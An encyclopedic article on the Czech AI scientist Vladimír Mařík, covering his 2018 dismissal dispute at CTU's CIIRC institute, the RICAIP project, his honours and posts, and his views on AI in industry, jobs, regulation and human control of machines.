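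Mařík and Petráček put their cases to a senate committee on 20 June. According to Akademický senát ČVUT's *Zápis ze schůzky KVTD AS ČVUT konané dne 20. 6. 2018* (2018), Petráček, the rector, cited an audit which found that 22 million crowns of the building loan had been misspent. Mařík replied that he had never had authority over the loan and that some of the money had bought furniture for the rector's office. The bursar confirmed that another man had authorised the spending. Petráček also feared that CIIRC might leave CTU. Mařík said outside parties were interested in the institute but he would not agree to its leaving.

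Mařík admitted that he sometimes reacted emotionally and that both sides had made mistakes, especially in emails. He wanted to remain director until the end of 2020 and train a successor. He said he would probably leave CTU if he could not return. Petráček refused to reinstate him and planned an international competition for the post. On 27 June the full senate confirmed that the dismissal was entirely within the rector's powers, though it asked him to prevent any resulting damage.

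Mařík also challenged his dismissal in court, arguing that it was unlawful because the decision contained no reasons that a court could review. The Municipal Court in Prague rejected his claim. Janoušek (2018), in *Informace pro AS ČVUT*, told senators about the ruling on 2 October after receiving a copy from the rector, and Kybic also reported the outcome. Neither described the court's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the judges considered the substance of the complaint.

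### The plan for a ninth faculty

The most urgent problem was RICAIP, a planned Czech-German research centre with a budget of more than a billion crowns. CIIRC was to lead it, Mařík was its principal investigator, and the application was due on 15 November.

In July, Michael Valášek, the dean of mechanical engineering, called Wolfgang Wahlster, the head of the German partner institute, at the rector's request. Mařík accused the two of trying to take over the project behind his back. Valášek replied that he had only raised a legal question and asked who would pay salaries once the grant ended. He added that, after two months of argument, perhaps Mařík's idea of a takeover was worth exploring.

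On 30 August the project's steering committee approved a business plan with three options. CTU could turn CIIRC into a faculty, which the partners preferred, or a new organisation could run RICAIP instead, as either a public research institution or a private non-profit. As Janoušek understood it, the only reason for the change was the dismissal, which had shown how easily a rector could destabilise an institute. A dean is safer because a faculty's own senate elects its dean. Mařík represented CTU on the four-member committee, so the preference was not purely German.

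Rector Petráček proposed a fourth option, an autonomous RICAIP department within CIIRC. CIIRC's director might need a board's consent to dismiss the department's head. According to Petráček, Mařík would not discuss this and referred vaguely to the German partner.

CIIRC's project manager, Vít Dočkal, left with his whole team on 31 August. Kučera told the senate on 3 October that he expected an 18 million crown shortfall and that some industrial partners were withdrawing. He proposed a research faculty with a single doctoral programme. Mařík said he had never wanted CIIRC to be a faculty, but blamed himself for failing to make it a respected part of the university. Janoušek pointed out that the senate could consider a new faculty only if the rector proposed one.

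Babiš came to CTU the next morning. Mařík told the senate that Babiš, as finance minister, had earlier assigned the institute the billion crowns. In a statement after the visit, Babiš accepted Petráček's right to dismiss a director but complained that Petráček had not found an equally capable replacement. He wrote that the institute was now "almost in ruins" and that he had come as a mediator.

Kybic, who was at the meeting, saw it as outright pressure. CTU was also developing aircraft engines with GE Aviation and needed another 1 to 1.5 billion crowns. Kybic wrote on the forum that the prime minister strongly hinted this money would be at risk unless CTU rehabilitated Mařík or made CIIRC a faculty. Babiš repeatedly denied trying to influence the university, but would not say clearly whether the two matters were linked. His own statement does not mention GE. Akademický senát ČVUT's *Zápis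 z 23. řádného zasedání Akademického senátu ČVUT* (2018) records that the possible link had come up in the senate a day earlier. Václav Hlaváč, a senator and deputy director of CIIRC, suggested that government support for the GE project might be connected with the institute's situation. When a colleague asked whether that didn't feel like blackmail, Hlaváč declined to comment.

A few days later Petráček rejected the faculty plan in an open letter published by CTU (ČVUT, 2018). He argued that the university could not lawfully create a faculty overnight, and certainly not before the RICAIP deadline. He also warned that at least half a dozen other successful research groups at CTU could ask for the same treatment, which would fragment the university. He thought new faculties should fill gaps in teaching, and he wrote that all eight existing faculties rejected the plan.

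Two deans immediately contradicted him in *Reakce na „otevřený dopis AO“ z 9. 10. 2018* (Lábus and Hrubeš, 2018), denying that they had rejected a new faculty so categorically. Ladislav Lábus, the dean of architecture, did not think a new faculty ideal but would have supported one if the alternative was losing RICAIP or CIIRC. Pavel Hrubeš, the dean of transportation sciences, had not ruled it out either, so the deans' opposition was broad but not unanimous.

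### The settlement

Petráček and CIIRC's management reached a compromise later that month with the government's help. On 31 October the senate approved a new statute and organisational rules for CIIRC, which remained a university institute. CIIRC announced that the changes gave it more independence, but did not explain what the rector could no longer do. The changes also created the post of scientific director for Mařík, separate from that of director.

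Ondřej Velek took over as director. One announcement calls this an appointment, but another from CIIRC shows that he was running the institute while CTU was still advertising the post. He was still director in 2023.

CIIRC's announcements do not say whether the new post gave Mařík any executive powers. Burget (2018), a researcher at CIIRC, had warned the rector in June that companies would lose trust in the institute if Mařík had none. Mařík gave up the directorship two years earlier than he had planned but did not carry out his threat to leave CTU.

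## What honours and posts has Mařík held, and what does he say about AI?

Mařík was still CIIRC's scientific director in January 2026, more than seven years after the settlement that gave him the post. He also directs RICAIP, the Czech-German centre whose future looked doubtful during the 2018 dispute. His honours include a Czech state medal and a fellowship of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. In interviews he has described AI as a tool that Czech industry badly needs and that people can learn to handle. He has said little about catastrophic risk since 2018. His main argument that machines will not escape human control is that they lack consciousness.

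### Honours

The dates below come from the CVs on the TA ČR and CertiCon websites, except the date of the IEEE fellowship, which comes from an online bibliography, *Vladimír Marík*.

| Year | Honour | Awarded by |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | State Prize | Czechoslovakia |
| 2003 | Cross of Honour for Science and Art | Austria |
| 2010 | Invention prize | Česká hlava ("Czech Head"), a national science award |
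| 2013 | Honorary doctorate | Brno University of Technology |
| 2015 | Silver Medal of George of Kunštát and Poděbrady | Czech minister of industry and trade |
| 2017 | Medal of Merit, for science | President of the Czech Republic |
| 2018 | Fellow | IEEE |
| 2023 | Honorary doctorate | NIMS University, Jaipur, India |

The IEEE made Mařík a fellow for "leadership in industrial applications of cybernetics", the most specific reason given for his honours. Some biographical notes date the fellowship to 2019. CertiCon attributes his state honours and 2010 invention prize only to his scientific achievements, so it is unclear which invention won. *Zničí nás roboti?* ("Will Robots Destroy Us?"), an interview for the weekly Reflex (Bendová, 2018), also lists a Chairman Team Award from Rockwell. Mařík edited an IEEE journal from 2005 to 2013.

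He told Czech Leaders that the Medal of Merit was the highest award he could get in the Czech Republic, although two state orders, the White Lion and the Order of Tomáš Garrigue Masaryk, rank above it.

Mařík's ties to India go beyond his Indian doctorate. In March 2024 he said in *Budoucnost strojírenství* (2024), a Hospodářské noviny supplement on engineering, that Jaipur was building an institute modelled on CIIRC, with CIIRC's support. The following year CTU's magazine covered the inauguration of "Mařík's Centre" in India, according to CIIRC's *Pražská Technika 2/2025* (2025). This is presumably the Jaipur institute.

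### Current and former posts

CTU's staff directory lists Mařík as CIIRC's scientific director, head of its Department of Intelligent Systems, chairman of its science council and director of RICAIP. The entry is undated, but CIIRC (2026) confirms his main post in its report on a staff meeting on 13 January 2026. He must have become director of RICAIP after April 2022, because RICAIP's *The Testbed for Industry 4.0 was Ceremoniously Opened at CIIRC CTU* (2022) lists Tilman Becker as director and Mařík as a board member.

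His position outside the university is harder to establish. In March 2024 he was vice-chairman of the government's Council for Research, Development and Innovation, an advisory body he had belonged to since at least 2018. It is unclear whether he still sits on it. Hospodářské noviny also described him as a former head of TA ČR's research board. According to Institut Equilibrium's *Management ve 21. století* (2021), he opened a conference for the institute. He was still discussing his experience there in a September 2025 interview, but his formal role at the institute is unclear.

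At CTU, Mařík now works under Michal Pěchouček, his former collaborator on agent systems, who became rector in 2026. CIIRC's management welcomed a rector who specialises in AI, but warned staff that any support would depend on demonstrable results.

### CIIRC's size and finances

CIIRC had a budget of about 355 million crowns in 2025 and employs more than 300 people. At the start of 2026 it was running 33 national and 36 European projects. It has grown more slowly than Mařík expected. In late 2017, when CIIRC had filled 180 positions, he told Czech Leaders that it would reach its capacity of 350 researchers within three years.

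Around 2025, Mařík told Czech Radio that CIIRC could support itself without much institutional funding from the state. Čabáková reports in *Vladimír Mařík in interview Hovory Tatiany Čabákové, Český Rozhlas* that the institute takes only 5% of CTU's budget because large industrial corporations commission most of its research. CIIRC's accounts don't support that explanation, since grants made up 72% of its 2025 budget, leaving at most 28% for company contracts and everything else. The institute depends on winning public competitions, and its management expected 2026 to be financially difficult.

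CIIRC says the education ministry's five-year evaluation in 2025 gave it the highest rating on every criterion. The evaluators also found that CIIRC was not known worldwide for any particular technology and that its basic research lagged behind its applied research. Mařík told Czech Leaders in 2017 that he recognised only good and bad research, not basic and applied, and that he put theorists and practical engineers in the same teams so that neither group became isolated. By 2026, CIIRC's management listed strengthening basic research among its priorities.

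### The Industry 4.0 initiative

In the mid-2010s Mařík led the experts who wrote the Czech government's Industry 4.0 initiative, its strategy for the country's factories. They came from universities, companies, employers' groups and state agencies. In 2017 CIIRC began hosting a National Centre for Industry 4.0, with Siemens, Škoda Auto and Brno University of Technology as founding partners.

Mařík told Czech Leaders that he wanted CIIRC to act as a go-between because the Czech Republic has no company like Siemens or IBM, and its small and medium-sized firms can't afford much research. The software company SAP, for example, installed its business system at the institute, where staff could connect it to real production equipment. Students would learn to use it, and CIIRC would then advise smaller firms that might otherwise buy such software without understanding it.

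Linet, a Czech maker of hospital beds, is an example of what a smaller company could get from the arrangement. CIIRC's scientists had helped it develop sensors that measure a patient's bodily functions at the bedside. Linet was also sending its newest bed to an experimental flat at CIIRC, where a network of sensors records movements and falls. The company would get feedback on the bed, and future hospital engineers would get to know it.

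By his own account, the plan has only partly worked. Mařík told Čabáková that the Czech share of CIIRC's funding was disproportionately small and that the institute served Czech industry less than he had hoped. In January 2026, CIIRC's managers said that companies had verified many of its prototypes but few were widely used. They thought start-ups were poorly suited to this kind of technology and preferred to develop small and medium-sized firms that would apply it over the long term. Mařík's agent systems had faced much the same problem twenty years earlier.

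### Robots at the other end of the internet

RICAIP grew out of an improvisation in 2016, when CIIRC signed an agreement with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) during a visit by the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Merkel promised a million euros for shared equipment. Mařík told Czech Leaders that the German side had the money within 14 days and bought 16 collaborative robots, which are designed to work safely beside people. The Czech side was still waiting for its share in late 2017.

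CIIRC wanted to use the robots in its production line but could not afford to transport them. The researchers left them in Germany and connected them over the internet:

1. The Prague team sent the designs of its products to Germany electronically, and colleagues there printed them.
2. The line combined machines on CIIRC's ground floor, heavy robots in its basement and two of the robots in Germany.
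3. The team tuned the robots' functions and watched them on a screen in Prague through Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. A second screen showed whether the connection in Germany was working as planned.

Mařík called this Europe's first virtual testbed. The experiment showed that the two sites could share a task, but his account includes no figures for delays, lost connections or output, so it is unclear how well such a line would perform in regular production.

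The idea became the basis of RICAIP, which did get its grant after the 2018 dispute. The EU and the Czech education ministry provided €48.5 million, or almost 1.2 billion crowns, over six years. CIIRC's share was 690 million crowns, more than half. Its partners are DFKI; ZeMA, an automation research centre in Saarbrücken; and CEITEC, a research institute at Brno University of Technology. Together they link test sites in Prague, Brno and Saarbrücken.

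Much of that money went into the Prague testbed, a factory floor where researchers and companies can try out equipment and production methods without interrupting a real plant. It reopened on 28 April 2022, rebuilt and enlarged, after more than three years of operation. It covers 1,700 square metres and has almost forty types of robot, 3D printers, machine tools and its own 5G network. Visitors can experiment with these or connect their own machines. By the end of March 2022, suppliers had delivered technology worth 315 million crowns. Rector Petráček attended the reopening with Mařík and praised the testbed for bringing CTU into prestigious European projects.

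RICAIP named Siemens, Volkswagen, Lego and Airbus among the users but gave no figures for what they had gained. Some other CIIRC projects offer better evidence of practical use. For Lego's factory in Kladno, the institute developed a machine-learning system that adjusts the vibrating feeders on packaging lines, a job operators used to do. Blumenbecker, an automation company, used CIIRC's software to time robot movements on several lines it later installed for customers. In September 2026 a Korean-Czech robotics centre opened at the testbed, as CIIRC announced in *Korea and Czech Republic Open Joint Advanced Robotics Center in Prague*.

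### AI in industry, and the electricity it needs

Mařík's idea of useful AI comes from his own research. In 2018 he told Bendová about a robotic seal he had seen in Japan, which nuzzled anyone who touched or spoke to it, and about a robot that played the trumpet. He called production planning the "real miracle", where nobody sees a robot but the program saves a great deal of human work. In 2024 he told Hospodářské noviny that Czech industry, which he put at a third of the economy, could not become competitive without using AI on a massive scale.

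He thought the country lacked a product of its own. Czech companies made screws for cars and components for computers, or wrote parts of software that foreign firms sold. He said that he and his colleagues had recommended five years earlier that the country specialise in drones, because it was strong in engineering, aviation and software. He said it could have become a "drone power" by 2022 if it had prepared.

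Mařík worried more about AI's electricity use than most people who discussed AI at the time. He said Ireland expected computing to use 32% of its electricity in 2027, and complained that Czech planners had left AI out of their calculations. But he thought AI could also help run the grid, because hundreds of small local power sources would need coordinating in real time, which a human operator couldn't do. He cited an International Energy Agency estimate that AI control could save up to 15% of energy.

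He preferred a European fusion reactor as a new source of power and wanted the Czechs to develop it with France and Finland. He was sceptical of small modular reactors, partly because he mistakenly believed that NuScale, their leading American developer, had gone bankrupt. NuScale had cancelled its first power plant project, planned for Idaho, but stayed in business.

### Jobs, deepfakes and regulation

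Mařík has been consistently optimistic about jobs. In 2018 he told Bendová not to believe alarming reports. He said Czech firms were already installing robots on a large scale, which he blamed on union pressure for a higher minimum wage, yet there were no queues of unemployed workers. He expected people to move into care, education and entertainment, or to share the remaining work and have more free time. In 2024 he argued that every technological revolution had eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. He acknowledged that white-collar workers felt threatened for the first time, but expected them to retrain and learn to work with AI.

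That new feature weakens his argument from history. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical and routine work, and many displaced workers or their children moved into offices. If AI also does office work, the past is a weaker guide to where people will go next. Pěchouček is less confident. In an E15 magazine interview that CTU (2026) featured in July, he warned of a possible "brutal" transformation of the labour market.

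In 2024 Mařík called deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings) extraordinarily dangerous and wanted the law to treat them as crimes. He looked to the EU's AI Act, then close to approval, to regulate content internationally. The final Act is narrower. It mainly sets duties for those who make or use AI systems, and it requires deepfakes to be labelled but does not criminalise them.

Mařík put more faith in education. He wanted schools to teach AI from the primary level and a public campaign to explain it, because people overwhelmed by the internet could no longer check what they read. In May 2026 Pěchouček expressed a similar concern in the magazine Hrot, according to CTU (2026). He thought the greatest danger was that people would gradually lose the ability to make decisions, and did not fear that AI would take over the world.

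### Could machines escape human control?

In 2018, Bendová asked Mařík whether she would live to see AI equal human intelligence. He answered that neither of them would, and that they should be glad. His first reason was that chips could not shrink below the size of an atom, a limit he expected the industry to reach within 10 to 15 years. His second was that machines were made of silicon, whereas consciousness appeared to depend on living matter that changes and reproduces. He thought it would be unrealistic for "many more centuries" to expect an artificial brain to replace the human one in all areas.

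He still took the dangers seriously. When Bendová mentioned warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, Mařík took them to mean that humanity must stop at a certain point or destroy itself. He agreed that people should decide how much autonomy to allow machines. His most concrete fear was of robotic soldiers with powerful weapons that humans did not fully control. He said that someone would always want to continue for profit but that the danger was great enough to force humanity to stop, though he did not explain how.

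By 2024 his tone was calmer. He compared AI to a better screwdriver, with which a careless user could poke out an eye, and complained about "crazy articles" predicting that it would destroy us. He told Hospodářské noviny that a machine might recognise people, greet them and work with them, but that it only simulated thought and was not aware of what it was doing. He said engineers would need living matter, even if artificially made, to reproduce emotion or self-awareness, and he was not sure that would ever happen.

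This doesn't settle the question of control, because a program that isn't conscious can still do something its operators don't want and can't stop in time. Mařík's own example, autonomous weapons, worried him because of what they might do without supervision.

He also argued that AI was "transparent" because it used comprehensible algorithms to build models from huge amounts of data. But engineers can understand how they trained a model without being able to predict what it will do. His former colleagues at Rockwell had faced a simpler form of this problem when they could not guarantee how agents would behave together, even though they had written the agents' rules themselves. His explanation also weakens his 2018 forecast, which assumed that better AI would require smaller chips, because by 2024 he was attributing AI's most impressive abilities to data.

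In 2024 Mařík considered cybersecurity the most worrying threat, and he said that defenders were a step or two behind the people who wrote viruses. He was describing human attackers, but in July 2026 Pěchouček told E15 that he had long warned AI itself would one day be able to carry out a cyberattack, and that this was now happening. The comparison of AI with a screwdriver fits such a system badly.

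Jan Romportl, another Czech AI specialist, disagrees with Mařík more directly. In the September interview *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni* (Impuls, 2026), he accepts that AI may soon help with disease, energy and climate change, but warns that humanity could gradually lose control over its own fate to it.

Mařík wrote *Proč se nebát umělé inteligence?* ("Why Not to Fear Artificial Intelligence") with Michal Trčka, David Černý and others. Černý wrote the chapter on hostile superintelligence. Petráček, who had dismissed Mařík six years earlier, was the book's godfather at its launch in November 2024, according to CIIRC's *Why not to worry about artificial intelligence?* (2024). That December, Mařík argued for much more investment in AI research, as CIIRC noted in *Vladimír Mařík in Academix revue*. In a September 2025 interview, he discussed the Czech economy, society's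 adaptation to AI and the sharing of knowledge, according to CIIRC's *Vladimír Mařík in MM Průmyslové spektrum*.

Different questions may therefore explain his change of tone as much as a change of mind does. Bendová asked him about the end of humanity, while Hospodářské noviny interviewed him for a supplement on engineering.

### Research money and university senates

Mařík wants the state to choose a few national priorities and fund large teams for the long term. He told Hospodářské noviny that Germany was spending two billion euros a year on AI, while the Czech Republic had no long-term funding for it. He also objected that large research facilities could get support in 2022 only if they had already received it for eight to ten years, which excluded newer ones such as CIIRC's.

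He complained most strongly about a 12.5-billion-crown programme for top research. CIIRC's robotics project, Roboprox, won almost half a billion, but only after what he called enormous effort and lobbying. Next-AI, a proposal by about twenty Czech experts for a national AI centre, failed. Mařík said that the ministry had obtained no expert reviews for the programme and that four of its officials had decided the appeals. This is the account of a losing applicant who was also vice-chairman of the council that advised the government on research.

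Mařík warned that leading scientists would leave, citing Tomáš Mikolov, who he said had not won a single Czech grant in five years at CIIRC. He called Mikolov the father of ChatGPT, which is an exaggeration. OpenAI built ChatGPT, and Mikolov is best known for word2vec, an influential method of representing words as lists of numbers. Mikolov did leave CTU on 27 March 2025. Mařík argued for more support for science at a conference that same day, according to the moderator's report, *Zpráva z panelu „AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI“* (2025). Mikolov's departure is consistent with the warning, but the report does not give his reasons, so it does not show that grants were the cause.

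The funding has since improved. A European programme selected a Czech "AI Factory" project in which CIIRC is taking part, and in April 2026 CTU (2026) announced the launch of a National Artificial Intelligence Center with six universities and dozens of companies. CIIRC had helped prepare a proposal for a centre of that name, and in January the proposal was still awaiting evaluation. The new centre probably came out of that proposal, though it is unclear how much of Next-AI it retains.

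Mařík's criticism of universities has hardly changed. In 2018 he told Bendová that universities received money per student, not for excellence, and that the system favoured "greyness" over people with vision. In 2024 he objected that a bachelor's student had just become chair of CTU's academic senate, and said the state should not let students decide the direction of institutions with budgets in the billions. Czech law limits students to half the seats in a senate, so they cannot decide this alone.

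Mařík blames the law for leaving universities with elected managers whose decisions the senates restrict. His own experience only partly supports him. CTU's senate approved both CIIRC and its later statute, and a rector, not the senate, dismissed him. Mařík answers that the senate had chosen that rector. He pointed to "normally managed" universities abroad as the alternative, but did not explain who would appoint or could remove the leaders of Czech universities run that way.
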